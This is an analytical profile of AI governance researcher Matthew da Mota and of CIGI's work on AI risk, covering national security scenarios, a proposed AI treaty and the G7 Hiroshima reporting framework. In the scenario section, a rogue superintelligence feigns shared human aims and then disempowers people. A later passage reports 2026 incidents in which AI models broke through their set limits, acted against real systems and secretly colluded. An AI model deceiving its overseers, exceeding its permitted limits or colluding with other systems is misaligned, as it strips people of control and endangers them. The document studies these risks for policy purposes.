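# Matthew da Mota on Global AI Risk Governance, at CIGI and After

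## Who is Matthew da Mota, and what did he do at CIGI?

Matthew da Mota is a Canadian researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and its consequences for national security. Until October 2025 he was senior research associate and program manager of the Global AI Risks Initiative at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. The Initiative works on international governance of the gravest risks from advanced AI. He then moved to the Canadian SHIELD Institute, a newer think tank that works on economic and defence policy. His first post there was senior policy researcher, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, a CIGI report from February 2026. By June 2026 he was the institute's research director for emerging technology, according to The Wire Report's *Q&A* (2026), an article about the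 institute's poor rating of the federal AI strategy on sovereignty.

### Training and career

Da Mota came to AI policy from literary history. The University of Toronto's *Alumni Thesis Topics (2005–present)* lists his doctoral dissertation in comparative literature, *Once upon a time in the Oeste*, under 13 March 2023. It covers epic, narrative and history in the early modern Iberian world. Queen's University's profile *Matthew da Mota* describes his doctoral research more broadly, as work on how historical narrative, written evidence and political power are related.

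He has carried that interest into his writing on AI. *Libraries and Research Institutions Will Need Strong AI Governance*, an essay he wrote alone while at the Initiative, starts from the American philosopher Hayden White's argument that a written history arranges scattered facts into a story people can make sense of. Da Mota extends this idea to libraries and archives, where the order of the holdings suggests certain paths to a researcher, and AI tools now do some of the ordering.

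Da Mota's work after the doctorate is harder to put in order. According to Queen's University, he first worked on international AI governance and security at CIGI's Digital Policy Hub, a programme for emerging scholars. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship, shared by the Hub and the University of Toronto's Media Ethics Lab, in which he studied how AI is changing research and the production of knowledge. Queen's doesn't mention the Initiative, where CIGI credits him as senior research associate and program manager from December 2024 at the latest. CIGI's author notes on him don't mention the fellowship.

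The most likely order is doctorate, Hub, fellowship, Initiative. A fellowship after the Initiative would have to fit into the roughly four months between October 2025 and February 2026, when he was already at SHIELD. Queen's University's line about AI governance and security at the Hub may also be a loose description of the Initiative job. The exact dates of the fellowship, and of any separate post at the Hub, are unclear.

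Da Mota probably became the Initiative's program manager during 2024, and he held the post for at least ten months. Dawn Dimowo was program manager when Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) published *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, the Initiative's proposal for a treaty on AI, but da Mota had the job by December 2024. ENS's *Matthew da Mota*, a speaker page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, gives him the Initiative title for a session on trust in AI on "02/11/2025". That date conflicts with this timeline if it means 2 November, but fits if it means 11 February, around the time of the AI summit in Paris.

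### CIGI and the Global AI Risks Initiative

CIGI calls itself an independent, non-partisan think tank, and it publishes peer-reviewed research meant to influence policy makers. It has received money from the Government of Canada, the Government of Ontario and its founder Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry. According to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative*, the American grant-maker recommended $300,000 specifically for the Initiative, as part of its funding on potential risks from advanced AI.

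Balsillie also funds SHIELD, which started with a $10-million donation through the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, according to Decoder.ca's *Balsillie-Backed Think Tank Taps New Leaders* (2025). Da Mota moved between two organisations with a common backer. This is useful context for his later case for Canadian technological sovereignty, but it is not evidence that a funder shaped what he wrote. CIGI states in its reports that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily its own.

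The Initiative's executive director is Duncan Cass-Beggs, da Mota's most frequent co-author on AI risk. Cass-Beggs led the strategic foresight unit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from 2016 to 2022, according to the OECD's profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*. Foresight means planning for several possible futures instead of one forecast, and the Initiative uses this approach in its work. CIGI created the Initiative to advance the international governance it expects global AI risks to require. The Initiative works to persuade policy makers, AI researchers and civil society that the risks matter, and then to give governments policy options they could use.

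Da Mota was both a senior research associate and program manager at the Initiative. Earlier in 2024, different people had held these positions, with Stephen Clare and Zaheed Kara as senior research associates and Dimowo as program manager. His CIGI biographies mention research on the national security implications of AI, its international governance, and models for handling the most significant global risks while sharing the benefits fairly. There is less public information about his management work. The best-documented event of his time there is a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, which the Initiative ran with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote the report on the workshop, but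 CIGI does not specify who did what to organise it.

He also led work well outside the Initiative's usual subject. Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research* names him as chair of the expert team that drafted CAN/DGSI 128:2025, a national standard for the use of AI in universities, laboratories, libraries and archives. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Public Review Open* invited comments on the draft until 19 May 2025 and quoted da Mota under his Initiative title. The standard covers cataloguing, metadata and research data, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, and it follows more naturally from his fellowship than from the Initiative's mission.

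### The risks the Initiative works on

In this work, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human proficiency at most or all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that vastly exceeds it. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. AGI and ASI describe only a system's abilities, so operators might in principle keep control of a superintelligent system yet lose control of a weaker one.

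The Initiative treats AGI and ASI as possibly close together in time, for a reason Cass-Beggs and colleagues gave in 2024. Training a large model usually takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one AI system able to do AI research could run many copies at once, day and night, to develop better AI. Those improvements would speed up the next round. If so, getting from today's systems to roughly human level could take longer than getting from human level to far beyond it. The authors present this path as hypothetical and call the pace of development highly uncertain.

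Their account of loss of control begins with autonomous agents, AI systems that make plans and pursue goals with limited oversight. Companies want these agents because their independence is useful, but it also makes them harder to understand and correct. Switching an agent off could be difficult if it had become part of something people depend on, such as financial markets, or if it could copy itself quickly. People could also lose control gradually, without any system seizing it, by handing over one job after another to AI that is cheaper, faster and more reliable, until they no longer make the important decisions.

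Many harms from AI fall outside the programme's central concern. Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort risks by scope, from individual to global, and by severity, with harms people can adapt to at one end and fatal ones at the other. Their chart includes algorithmic bias, privacy breaches and lost jobs, but the argument for international action concentrates on risks that are both global and extreme. These include loss of control and weaponization, such as terrorists or hostile states using AI to engineer a pathogen or disable critical infrastructure.

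The authors argue that such risks need international action mainly because they cross borders. A government can regulate companies on its own territory, but a pathogen or an uncontrollable AI system that originates elsewhere can still reach its citizens, so even the strictest domestic laws cannot guarantee a country's safety. The authors question the legitimacy of a small number of people in a handful of companies deciding whether and how to build systems that surpass human abilities, since those decisions affect people everywhere who have no part in them. They also argue that markets alone would not spread the benefits, because private firms have too little reason to supply global public goods such as vaccines or green technology.

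The point about borders is persuasive in giving every government an interest in what the others do, but it does not give the leading country enough reason to hold back, because that country may expect to gain more from being first than it would lose from the shared danger. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge this difficulty, since cooperation would probably have to include every government with jurisdiction over the most advanced AI companies. They advise other states to lay the groundwork for cooperation that the leading powers could join later if they are unwilling now. In 2024, Cass-Beggs and colleagues conceded that the extreme outcomes may seem unlikely, and based their case on the fact that nobody can currently rule them out.

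Da Mota was not an author of that 2024 paper, so its arguments cannot be assumed to be his, but he endorsed its main premise soon afterwards. In *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) wrote that Canada's new institute should concentrate on the most severe global-scale risks, those "that countries can only address through collaboration", and gave loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI as examples.

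### The paper on the Global South

In December 2024 the Initiative made its case to poorer countries in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024). The paper addressed more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore. Abungu and colleagues used "highly capable AI" to mean the leading systems they expected in five to ten years, able to do economically valuable tasks at or above human level and to pursue long-term goals with little or no human intervention. This definition is close to AGI but puts more weight on economically useful work.

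They argue that such systems would do most harm in places with existing weaknesses, such as fragile state institutions, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and economies that depend on cheap labour and exports. They use Myanmar to show how fast a technology from abroad can arrive. Less than one percent of its people had internet access in 2011, and roughly 44 percent did by 2020. Access brought information and economic opportunities, but also platforms on which hate speech and disinformation worsened ethnic violence.

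The economic part of the argument concerns trade. Many countries in the Global South compete by offering low-cost labour. AI seems likely to affect cognitive work first, including the information technology services and telemarketing that companies in rich countries have moved offshore. Those companies could automate the work and bring it home. As AI improves robots, low-skill manual jobs could follow, and poorer economies could lose much of the export income they depend on. Meanwhile, the productivity gains would go mostly to the countries that build the systems and have the infrastructure and skilled workers to use them. Much of this rests on economists' projections, and the authors present it as what AI could do.

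They describe five further dangers: more destructive armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, manipulation on a new scale, deeper cultural subordination, and catastrophe, possibly human extinction, from AI that does not act on human values. Unlike the others, the last would threaten rich countries just as much.

Abungu and colleagues grant that poverty and war take up most of the attention and resources available to governments struggling with them. But they argue that highly capable AI can't be put off as a separate issue, because it would make those problems worse. They ask everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have over how the technology develops. This request is hard to reconcile with the limited bargaining power they describe, at least for any one country acting alone, which helps explain why a programme devoted to international governance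 would publish the paper.

CIGI credits da Mota on this paper as senior research associate and program manager, in the same list as the editors and the designer. The five authors are Cecil Abungu, Marie Victoire Iradukunda, Duncan Cass-Beggs, Aquila Hassan and Raqda Sayidali. The credit shows that he managed the programme when the paper came out, but it does not make him responsible for the argument, and CIGI does not specify what he contributed. The staff credited on the treaty paper earlier that year were also its authors, so it is easy to mistake him for an author here.

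### Main writings on AI

Da Mota usually writes with others. Queen's University lists five of his publications for 2026, and he wrote only one of them alone, a magazine article about the Arctic. The essay on libraries is the only one of his main writings on AI that he wrote alone. The essay is undated, but he wrote it while the research standard was still being prepared, so it dates from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

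- 2024 or 2025: *Libraries and Research Institutions Will Need Strong AI Governance*. Sole author.
- 12 December 2024: *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*. Co-written with Duncan Cass-Beggs.
- 13 June 2025: *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*. Co-written with Christo Hall and Emily Osborne.
- 6 February 2026: *AI National Security Scenarios*. Co-written with Duncan Cass-Beggs, the first-named author.
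- April 2026: *Move Deliberately and Build Things*, on AI in Canadian public services. Co-written with Shirley Anne Scharf.
- Forthcoming in 2026, according to Queen's University: *Navigation by Sextant & Astrocompass*, on AI adoption in the Canadian Armed Forces. Co-written with Colonel Adam Moore, the first-named author.

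## Which AI futures does he want governments to prepare for?

In their February 2026 scenarios report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to prepare for every level of AI progress up to superintelligence, which they treat as possible by 2030. The report does not separate da Mota's judgments from Cass-Beggs's.

### The workshop and its limits

Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the scenarios from a background paper that participants received before the Ottawa workshop. Participants discussed the scenarios in small groups, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, led two of the groups. The hosts ran the day under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. An appendix summarizes the discussions. Participants could comment on a draft, but the final text may not reflect their views.

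A workshop like this can show what might follow if a scenario came true, where governments have no plan, and what officials take for granted. It can't establish how likely any scenario is, because the organizers chose the scenarios and asked participants to assume they had happened. The appendix attributes opinions to "some" or "multiple" participants without giving counts, and outsiders can't tell whether a remark about superintelligence came from an AI researcher or an intelligence official. The executive summary presents the need to prepare for AGI or ASI within five years as the workshop's overarching finding, but it is safer to read this as the authors' own position, which many participants seem to have shared.

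### From 30 combinations to five scenarios

The method starts with three uncertainties. One is how far AI capabilities will advance by 2030, for which Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out five trajectories:

- Stall: AI is barely more capable than today.
- Plateau: AI improves, then slows because a few key abilities prove hard to reach.
- Fast: progress continues at a steady pace and AI is on course for human level, but has not reached it.
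- Accelerating: AI reaches AGI, possibly because it does more and more of the research itself.
- Exponential: many copies of AGI working together produce ASI.

They then ask whether people can reliably control the systems, and treat control as either high or low. The last uncertainty is whether the frontier has many developers, two rivals, or one developer with an unassailable lead. Five trajectories, two levels of control and three patterns of leadership make 30 combinations.

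The authors chose mostly extreme cases from these because they considered such cases harder to handle and neglected by governments. They merged the plateau with fast progress because people living through a plateau could not be sure it would last. For AI below human level, they kept only the controllable versions. Control seems more achievable there, and reliable systems would spread further, creating more opportunities for misuse.

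They skipped AGI because they expect ASI to follow it almost immediately. They consider ASI that people can control highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policy makers are counting on it.

The authors also call a five-year stall highly unrealistic, so by their own account, three of the five scenarios depend on assumptions they don't expect to hold. The other two, Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI, are closer to what they seem to think could happen.

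### The five futures

In AI Stall, the technology is only slightly better in 2030 than in 2026, but it is cheap, more reliable and used almost everywhere. The main danger is misuse. AI helps attackers more than defenders in hacking and bioterrorism, because defenders are slow to adopt it, and cheap autonomous weapons force armies to re-equip. Workshop participants thought that wider adoption alone would transform national security. They added that economies might come to depend on a few AI systems, so one failure could spread widely. Job losses could also cause unrest while AI was making lone attackers more capable.

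In Precarious Precipice, AI completes work that would take an expert hours or days but still lacks a few abilities needed for AGI, and experts disagree about how long that will last. Countries fall behind economically and militarily if they adopt AI too slowly. If they adopt it too fast, they come to rely on systems that can fail together, and may hand over so many decisions that people lose their influence over politics and the economy. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that no country could adopt AI at a sensible pace between these extremes alone, since its rivals would gain by moving faster. They also fear sudden military advances, such as a way to find the mobile nuclear weapons that a country depends on for retaliation.

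Participants discussing this future worried that if automation went deep enough, people would forget how to do the work by hand, including in infrastructure and supply chains. They also worried about a generation whose information came mostly from AI and about AI agents secretly working together.

That last concern soon stopped being hypothetical. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems. They say the incidents showed that AI could secretly collude to solve difficult tasks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention possible loss of control over AI agents within Precarious Precipice, but none of their scenarios focuses on AI that escapes control without reaching AGI. After those incidents, this looks like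 the most important combination they left out.

Hypercompetition begins with two or more superintelligent systems that their owners can control. In one version, two companies in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere each have a system. A chief executive and a few colleagues control each one, and the companies can make governments do what they want. In the other version, the American and Chinese governments have one each. The main danger is a catastrophic war, most likely caused by miscalculation while neither side is sure of the other's strength, although two evenly matched powers might settle into a stable balance. Participants expected governments to try to nationalize the companies once they understood what was at stake. They compared the contest between states to the Cold War and warned that a mistaken belief about who was ahead could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

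In Hyperpower, one company or government controls the only ASI and uses it to hold back all competitors. This could become a permanent tyranny, because the controlling group could impose its values on future generations. The authors doubt that constitutional checks would hold, even in an established democracy, if one faction controlled both the ASI and the armed forces.

The workshop considered an American and a Chinese version of Hyperpower. In the American version, participants thought the main risk was nuclear war, because a rival might strike before the gap grew too wide. They noted that even a false belief that someone had ASI could provoke such a strike. They identified no benefits in the Chinese version. Several assumed that American control would be safer because the United States is Canada's ally. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping that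 Canada could stay on good terms with the United States. This contrast reflects what participants assumed in March 2025 and is not evidence of how either government would behave.

In the rogue ASI scenario, which could end in human extinction, careful companies build safer systems, but reckless competitors reach superintelligence first and cannot control it. The ASI pretends to share human aims, wins trust with useful inventions, and pays or persuades people to act for it. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people and destroys or disempowers them. The authors strongly prefer prevention to an emergency response, because a system this capable could hide until it was too late to stop it.

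Participants considered measures as drastic as using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics around the world, and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. One participant compared preparing for rogue ASI to building wheelchair ramps, which also help people with baby carriages. Isolated networks, stockpiles and paper records would also help in many other disasters.

### The five percent argument

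Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only five percent, the consequences could be so large that governments would be irresponsible to have no plans. The five percent is an illustration rather than their own estimate, and they don't derive it from data. Elsewhere they write that AGI and ASI could be as little as one or two years away.

A simple calculation shows what the argument needs. Planning is worth the money when

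p × q × r × L > C

Suppose there is a five percent chance that AGI or ASI arrives, a ten percent chance that its arrival leads to disaster, and a loss of $1 trillion if it does. If planning removes five percent of that danger, its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $250 million, so any plan that costs less is worth having. If the chance of arrival were only half a percent, the limit would be $25 million, still enough for a team of analysts. Apart from the five percent chance of arrival, these inputs are invented, but they show that planning can be worthwhile even if the probability is low and the disaster would not end humanity.

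The calculation gives less support to expensive policies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" measures, which would help in most futures, from "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Protecting computer systems from attack is a no-regrets measure, while limiting how far societies automate is a necessary bet. They say it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, rather than take the conventional approach of adopting the no-regrets measures and holding the bets in reserve. They call the cost relatively modest but don't estimate it. If limits on automation cost a country $50 billion, they would need a five percent chance of averting the trillion-dollar disaster to be worthwhile. In the planning example that chance was 0.025 percent, 200 times smaller.

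One possible reply is that the potential loss includes human extinction, which is far worse than losing $1 trillion. But if the stakes can grow without limit, the same multiplication would justify almost any expense against almost any remote threat, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The same reasoning could also count against a policy that has a small chance of causing the catastrophe. A national programme to prepare for ASI could look to rivals like an attempt to build it, and the workshop participants thought that such perceptions might start a war.

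The best reply is that a five percent chance over five years, or about one percent a year, is not remote. The paper also requires credible evidence that rapid progress is possible, which rules out invented threats. These points are a good defence of planning, but governments would need much better estimates of q and r than a scenario workshop can provide before using them to justify costly restrictions.

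The choice of extreme cases is also open to objection, because three of the five scenarios involve ASI and a hurried reader could mistake that proportion for a forecast. Detailed stories also tend to feel more likely than vague ones, although every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. CFG, a think tank whose scenarios Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite, also used five futures but included a separate plateau, in which models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors. The only slow future in the Canadian report is the stall, which the report calls unrealistic.

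They can fairly reply that they stated their reasons and that an emergency plan has to be tested against hard cases. This reply is sound as long as nobody uses the five scenarios to divide a budget.

### Progress and forecasts in late 2026

Developments since the workshop make a stall look even less likely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, by the company's own measure, up from less than one percent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

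Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, so the company was using its own product to assess its own work. The figures also measure who leads the research, not how much faster it goes.

Precarious Precipice describes AI in 2030 as greatly helping human researchers but not replacing them. Anthropic seems to have reached that point about four years early. The company's figures also fit the start of the accelerating trajectory, in which AI's contribution to research speeds up progress. The two futures differ in whether the remaining problems get harder as fast as AI gets better at solving them, which the share of work led by AI does not show.

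Forecasters disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep improving itself very far on a fixed supply of computing power. In Patel's published conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of such a runaway process over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, put the chance of the runaway process above 50 percent. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

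Other forecasts put AGI much later. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) reports on a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, in which a panel of experts and proven forecasters gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. The panel used a demanding definition, which required AI to surpass top experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Forecasts therefore disagree partly because they define AGI differently.

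The five percent premise fits all of these forecasts well. Even Erdil, the sceptic in that conversation, gives an estimate two to four times higher, over a shorter period, for something closer to ASI than to AGI. A median of 2050 is also compatible with the premise. It would imply about a 13 percent chance within five years if the chance were the same every year, although the panel may have put less weight on the near future. Past predictions also give some reason to distrust the slowest forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public.

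Skipping AGI is harder to defend. If Erdil is right about the limits on self-improvement, AI could remain near human level for years. That period might bring the heaviest job losses, and it might be the last in which people could still negotiate limits from a position of strength. None of the five scenarios describes it. The authors could reply that Precarious Precipice raises many of the same problems and that a few years is a short time for diplomacy. The short time is a good reason to start early, but governments would still need to know what to do when AGI arrives.

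### What security practitioners expect

Many American security practitioners also expect a gap between AGI and ASI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of those surveyed, 87 percent had worked for the US government. Their median forecasts were 2032 for AGI-like systems and 2038 for the step to ASI, though 20 respondents said that step would never happen. A minority rejected the terms AGI and ASI as unhelpful for policy.

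This survey provides numbers from people in a similar line of work, which the Ottawa workshop could not. But the respondents were not a representative sample. The institute recruited them through professional networks and sent 350 invitations, so people already concerned about AI may have been more likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

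The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 percent. They were less pessimistic about mass death, as only 26 percent saw at least a one in ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. Many apparently imagine a gradual or limited loss of control, closer to Precarious Precipice than to Rogue ASI. This fits with the 39 percent who ranked people gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats, though 72 percent chose deliberate misuse by adversaries.

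Some of the answers support early preparation. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they thought society should accept, 61 percent put the risk at or above that limit. Respondents split evenly, 39 percent to 39 percent, on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and several added that governments have no procedure for acting on a warning. Without a warning, a policy held in reserve could come too late, which strengthens Cass-Beggs and da Mota's case for implementing some of the bets now.

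Their preferred solution is cooperation between rival powers, which they expect the worst risks to require. But respondents to the survey rated international coordination the least effective safeguard against catastrophe, with only 44 percent expressing confidence in it. Still, 61 percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons. Many respondents seem to want such agreements while doubting that they would work.

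## What international rules and institutions has he supported?

Da Mota's international proposals, all written with colleagues, range from a worldwide power to stop superintelligence to a stricter questionnaire for AI companies. The boldest appear in the scenarios report, where he and Cass-Beggs credit many of the ideas to others.

### A worldwide brake on superintelligence

Cass-Beggs and da Mota give recommendations that they say workshop participants raised, as well as their own. Their own overlap with the participants' but are less demanding on AGI and ASI.

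| Subject | Credited to participants | The authors' own list |
|---|---|---|
| War between AI powers | Arms control agreements, with limits on AI in key military decisions | Trust-building between rivals, the same military limits, and international monitoring of AI progress |
| Control by one group | Safeguards inside companies, inside countries and between countries | National or international mechanisms to stop a faction from taking over ASI |
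| AGI and ASI | No development of either, by anyone, until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable | The ability to stop ASI anywhere, if necessary, until there is enough evidence that people can control it |

The participants' version would require developers to get permission before building AGI, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota's version would have governments create the power to stop ASI and decide later whether to use it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't reject the stricter version, and they would probably want governments to use the power, since they think people are very unlikely to be able to control ASI. But this does not show that da Mota personally favours an immediate ban.

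They chose their policies for effectiveness and deliberately ignored whether governments would accept them today. They argue that a crisis can quickly change what is politically possible, as the 2008 financial crash and the COVID-19 pandemic did.

Both lists include agreed rules for sabotage and retaliation. These are meant to make an attack on a data centre less likely to start a war, because rival powers would know in advance which AI projects would provoke sabotage and how severe it would be. The weakness is that a country could hide its project. Workshop participants imagined a government that pretended to destroy its ASI and carried on in secret.

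The authors suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer from control by one group if an international body controlled the most powerful AI. Its members would include rival military powers, each able to threaten retaliation if another tried to seize the system. This is hard to reconcile with the authors' assumption that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence is effectively all-powerful over everyone who does not. If so, the threat of retaliation could deter an attempted takeover, but retaliation would be useless after a successful one, so the body would need to detect a plot early. The authors also admit that a small international faction might capture the body itself.

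Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose dividing the decision about whether a system is safe enough to build. Scientists would estimate its likely risks and benefits, and political leaders, ideally after consulting citizens, would decide what levels of each are acceptable. Scientists' expertise gives them no special right to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

Suppose experts estimate the yearly chance that a system causes a global catastrophe at between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, and governments will accept no more than 1 in 10,000. The lowest estimate is within the limit, while the highest is 20 times above it. The governments' limit is clear, but someone still has to decide which estimate to compare with it.

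The authors make one recommendation about cooperation in their own name, which is that all governments, especially those of the United States and China, should prepare to cooperate while they continue to develop and adopt AI at home. If those two refuse, other countries should start the groundwork. Measures on the authors' list that could help governments prepare include monitoring AI incidents, coordinating emergency responses, and reaching a shared understanding of global risks with rivals.

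### The Initiative's treaty proposal

The Initiative had already described institutions that could do this work in its 2024 proposal for a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges. Da Mota is not one of the proposal's four authors, but he and Cass-Beggs cite it in the scenarios report. They write there that preventing rogue ASI will probably require a binding agreement, at least between the leading AI powers.

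A framework convention is a treaty that sets shared aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. Countries can agree on the principles first, then negotiate urgent protocols without waiting to settle everything else. Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed three aims: to share the benefits of AI, to reduce global risks, and to make decisions about its future in a way that represents everyone affected. They sketched nine possible protocols and wanted to start with one on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

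- Negligible risk: countries could regulate the system or not, as they wished.
- Manageable risk: developers and users would need a licence. National authorities could issue it, but they would follow common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection against theft of the model.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory could develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody could develop the system, including the joint laboratory, until better safety methods brought the risk down.

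A commission of scientists would assess the risk of different kinds of systems, and a political council would set the boundaries between tiers. An agency would write licensing standards and check that countries followed them. The laboratory would build systems that were worth having but too risky for competing companies to build, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

Where scientists disagree about a risk, Cass-Beggs and colleagues want regulators to rely on the most cautious reasonable estimate. Under this rule, the imagined system above would exceed the limit. The rule gives companies a reason to fund better risk science, since narrowing the range of estimates could win them permission. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable. The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year comes from nuclear power, where it typically applies to severe damage to a reactor core.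 A global catastrophe would be far worse, so a stricter limit would make sense.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledged that methods for measuring dangerous abilities were in their infancy, that tools for tracking computing power around the world were not ready, and that countries had strong reasons to cheat or stay out. They suggested that a core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply everywhere.

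Da Mota co-wrote a paper on one of these institutions, *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which considered how such a laboratory might operate if governments chose ambitious cooperation. The paper compared it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would race to build AGI alone. It looked to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, for the lab's operating rules. It also examined how to keep sensitive information from leaking and how the lab should respond to a global security threat.

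Goldstein and Salib (2025) make a more direct case for a shared laboratory. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they argue that the United States and China would do best by jointly backing the world's leading AI lab. Da Mota and his co-authors set out a design and its limitations, rather than calling on governments to build it now.

### The G7 article

Da Mota published his most practical international proposal in June 2025, two days before the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta. He wrote it with Christo Hall, a researcher at the Initiative, and Emily Osborne of the Canadian SHIELD Institute. They wanted Canada, which held the G7 presidency, to strengthen the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's effort to encourage responsible development of advanced AI.

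The process began in 2023 under Japan's G7 presidency and produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for companies and other organizations, such as managing risk, sharing information and keeping systems secure. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 developed the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organizations describe how they follow the code. The framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD publishes the answers.

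Da Mota and his colleagues valued the framework because no other transparency scheme had comparable support from governments and companies, including the leading American developers. They mainly criticized it for letting an organization earn recognition by completing the form, even if its safety practices were poor or its answers were wrong. The organizers say a listing is not an endorsement, but da Mota and his colleagues thought it was still an incentive to take part, and companies can use it to look responsible.

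They proposed two remedies. First, governments could require companies in their jurisdictions to submit reports, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A country that preferred its own mandatory system could make it compatible with the G7 system. Second, the G7 could create a council with members from different sectors to review the reports, publish recommendations, improve the questionnaire and advise governments on policy.

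### How the rules would treat one company

Suppose a Montreal company has a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The company writes on the form that it tests every model thoroughly before release, and links to its safety policy. In reality, two employees tried the model for an afternoon, a week after its release.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a company submitting a report is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may ask for supporting information that is not public, but they do not assess the substance of the report. If the company has also committed to the code, the OECD lists its name and logo with the other participants. Companies face no penalty for not submitting a report.

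If Canada made reporting mandatory by law, the company would have to submit a report. If Canada instead made reporting a condition of contracts and funding, the company would have to report only if it wanted public money. Neither approach would stop the company from giving the false answer. To do that, the government would need powers such as inspections or penalties for false statements, which da Mota and his co-authors do not spell out.

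The review council could compare the answer with those of other companies and notice that it has no dates, testers or results. The council could recommend outside testing and change the next questionnaire to ask who tested the model, when, and what they found. The company would then have to disclose its weak testing or tell a much more specific lie. But the article does not propose giving the council power to remove anyone from the list, so the company could ignore the advice and keep its recognition.

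The two remedies therefore depend on each other. A review alone would miss the companies with the most to hide, because they would not report unless the law required it. A legal duty would produce more reports, but their quality would be uncertain without a review. Both remedies together would still require some way to check the facts.

### Kananaskis and after

The summit's emphasis was closer to the trend da Mota and his co-authors had warned about. Prime Minister Mark Carney closed the summit by announcing initiatives to increase trust in AI and its adoption in developing countries, according to *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) by IDRC, the Canadian development research agency that leads the initiatives.

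The framework has since changed, but not in the two ways they wanted. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 2 June 2026 and invited organizations to update their reports every year (OECD, 2026). It still describes participation as voluntary, and under the rules for the version 2.0 pilot, no one checks the substance of the reports.

Participation seems to have grown very little before the new version. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. As of 4 May 2026, 25 organizations had published reports, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the civil society group CAIDP. Reports for the OECD's next review were due by 1 September.

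The OECD's reviews do part of the proposed council's job by analysing what companies report. The OECD has also started a series of articles on the new submissions, including *Governing agentic AI*, which looks at how organizations manage AI agents. This work can spread good practice, but it is not the same as checking whether a company's answers are true or its precautions adequate.

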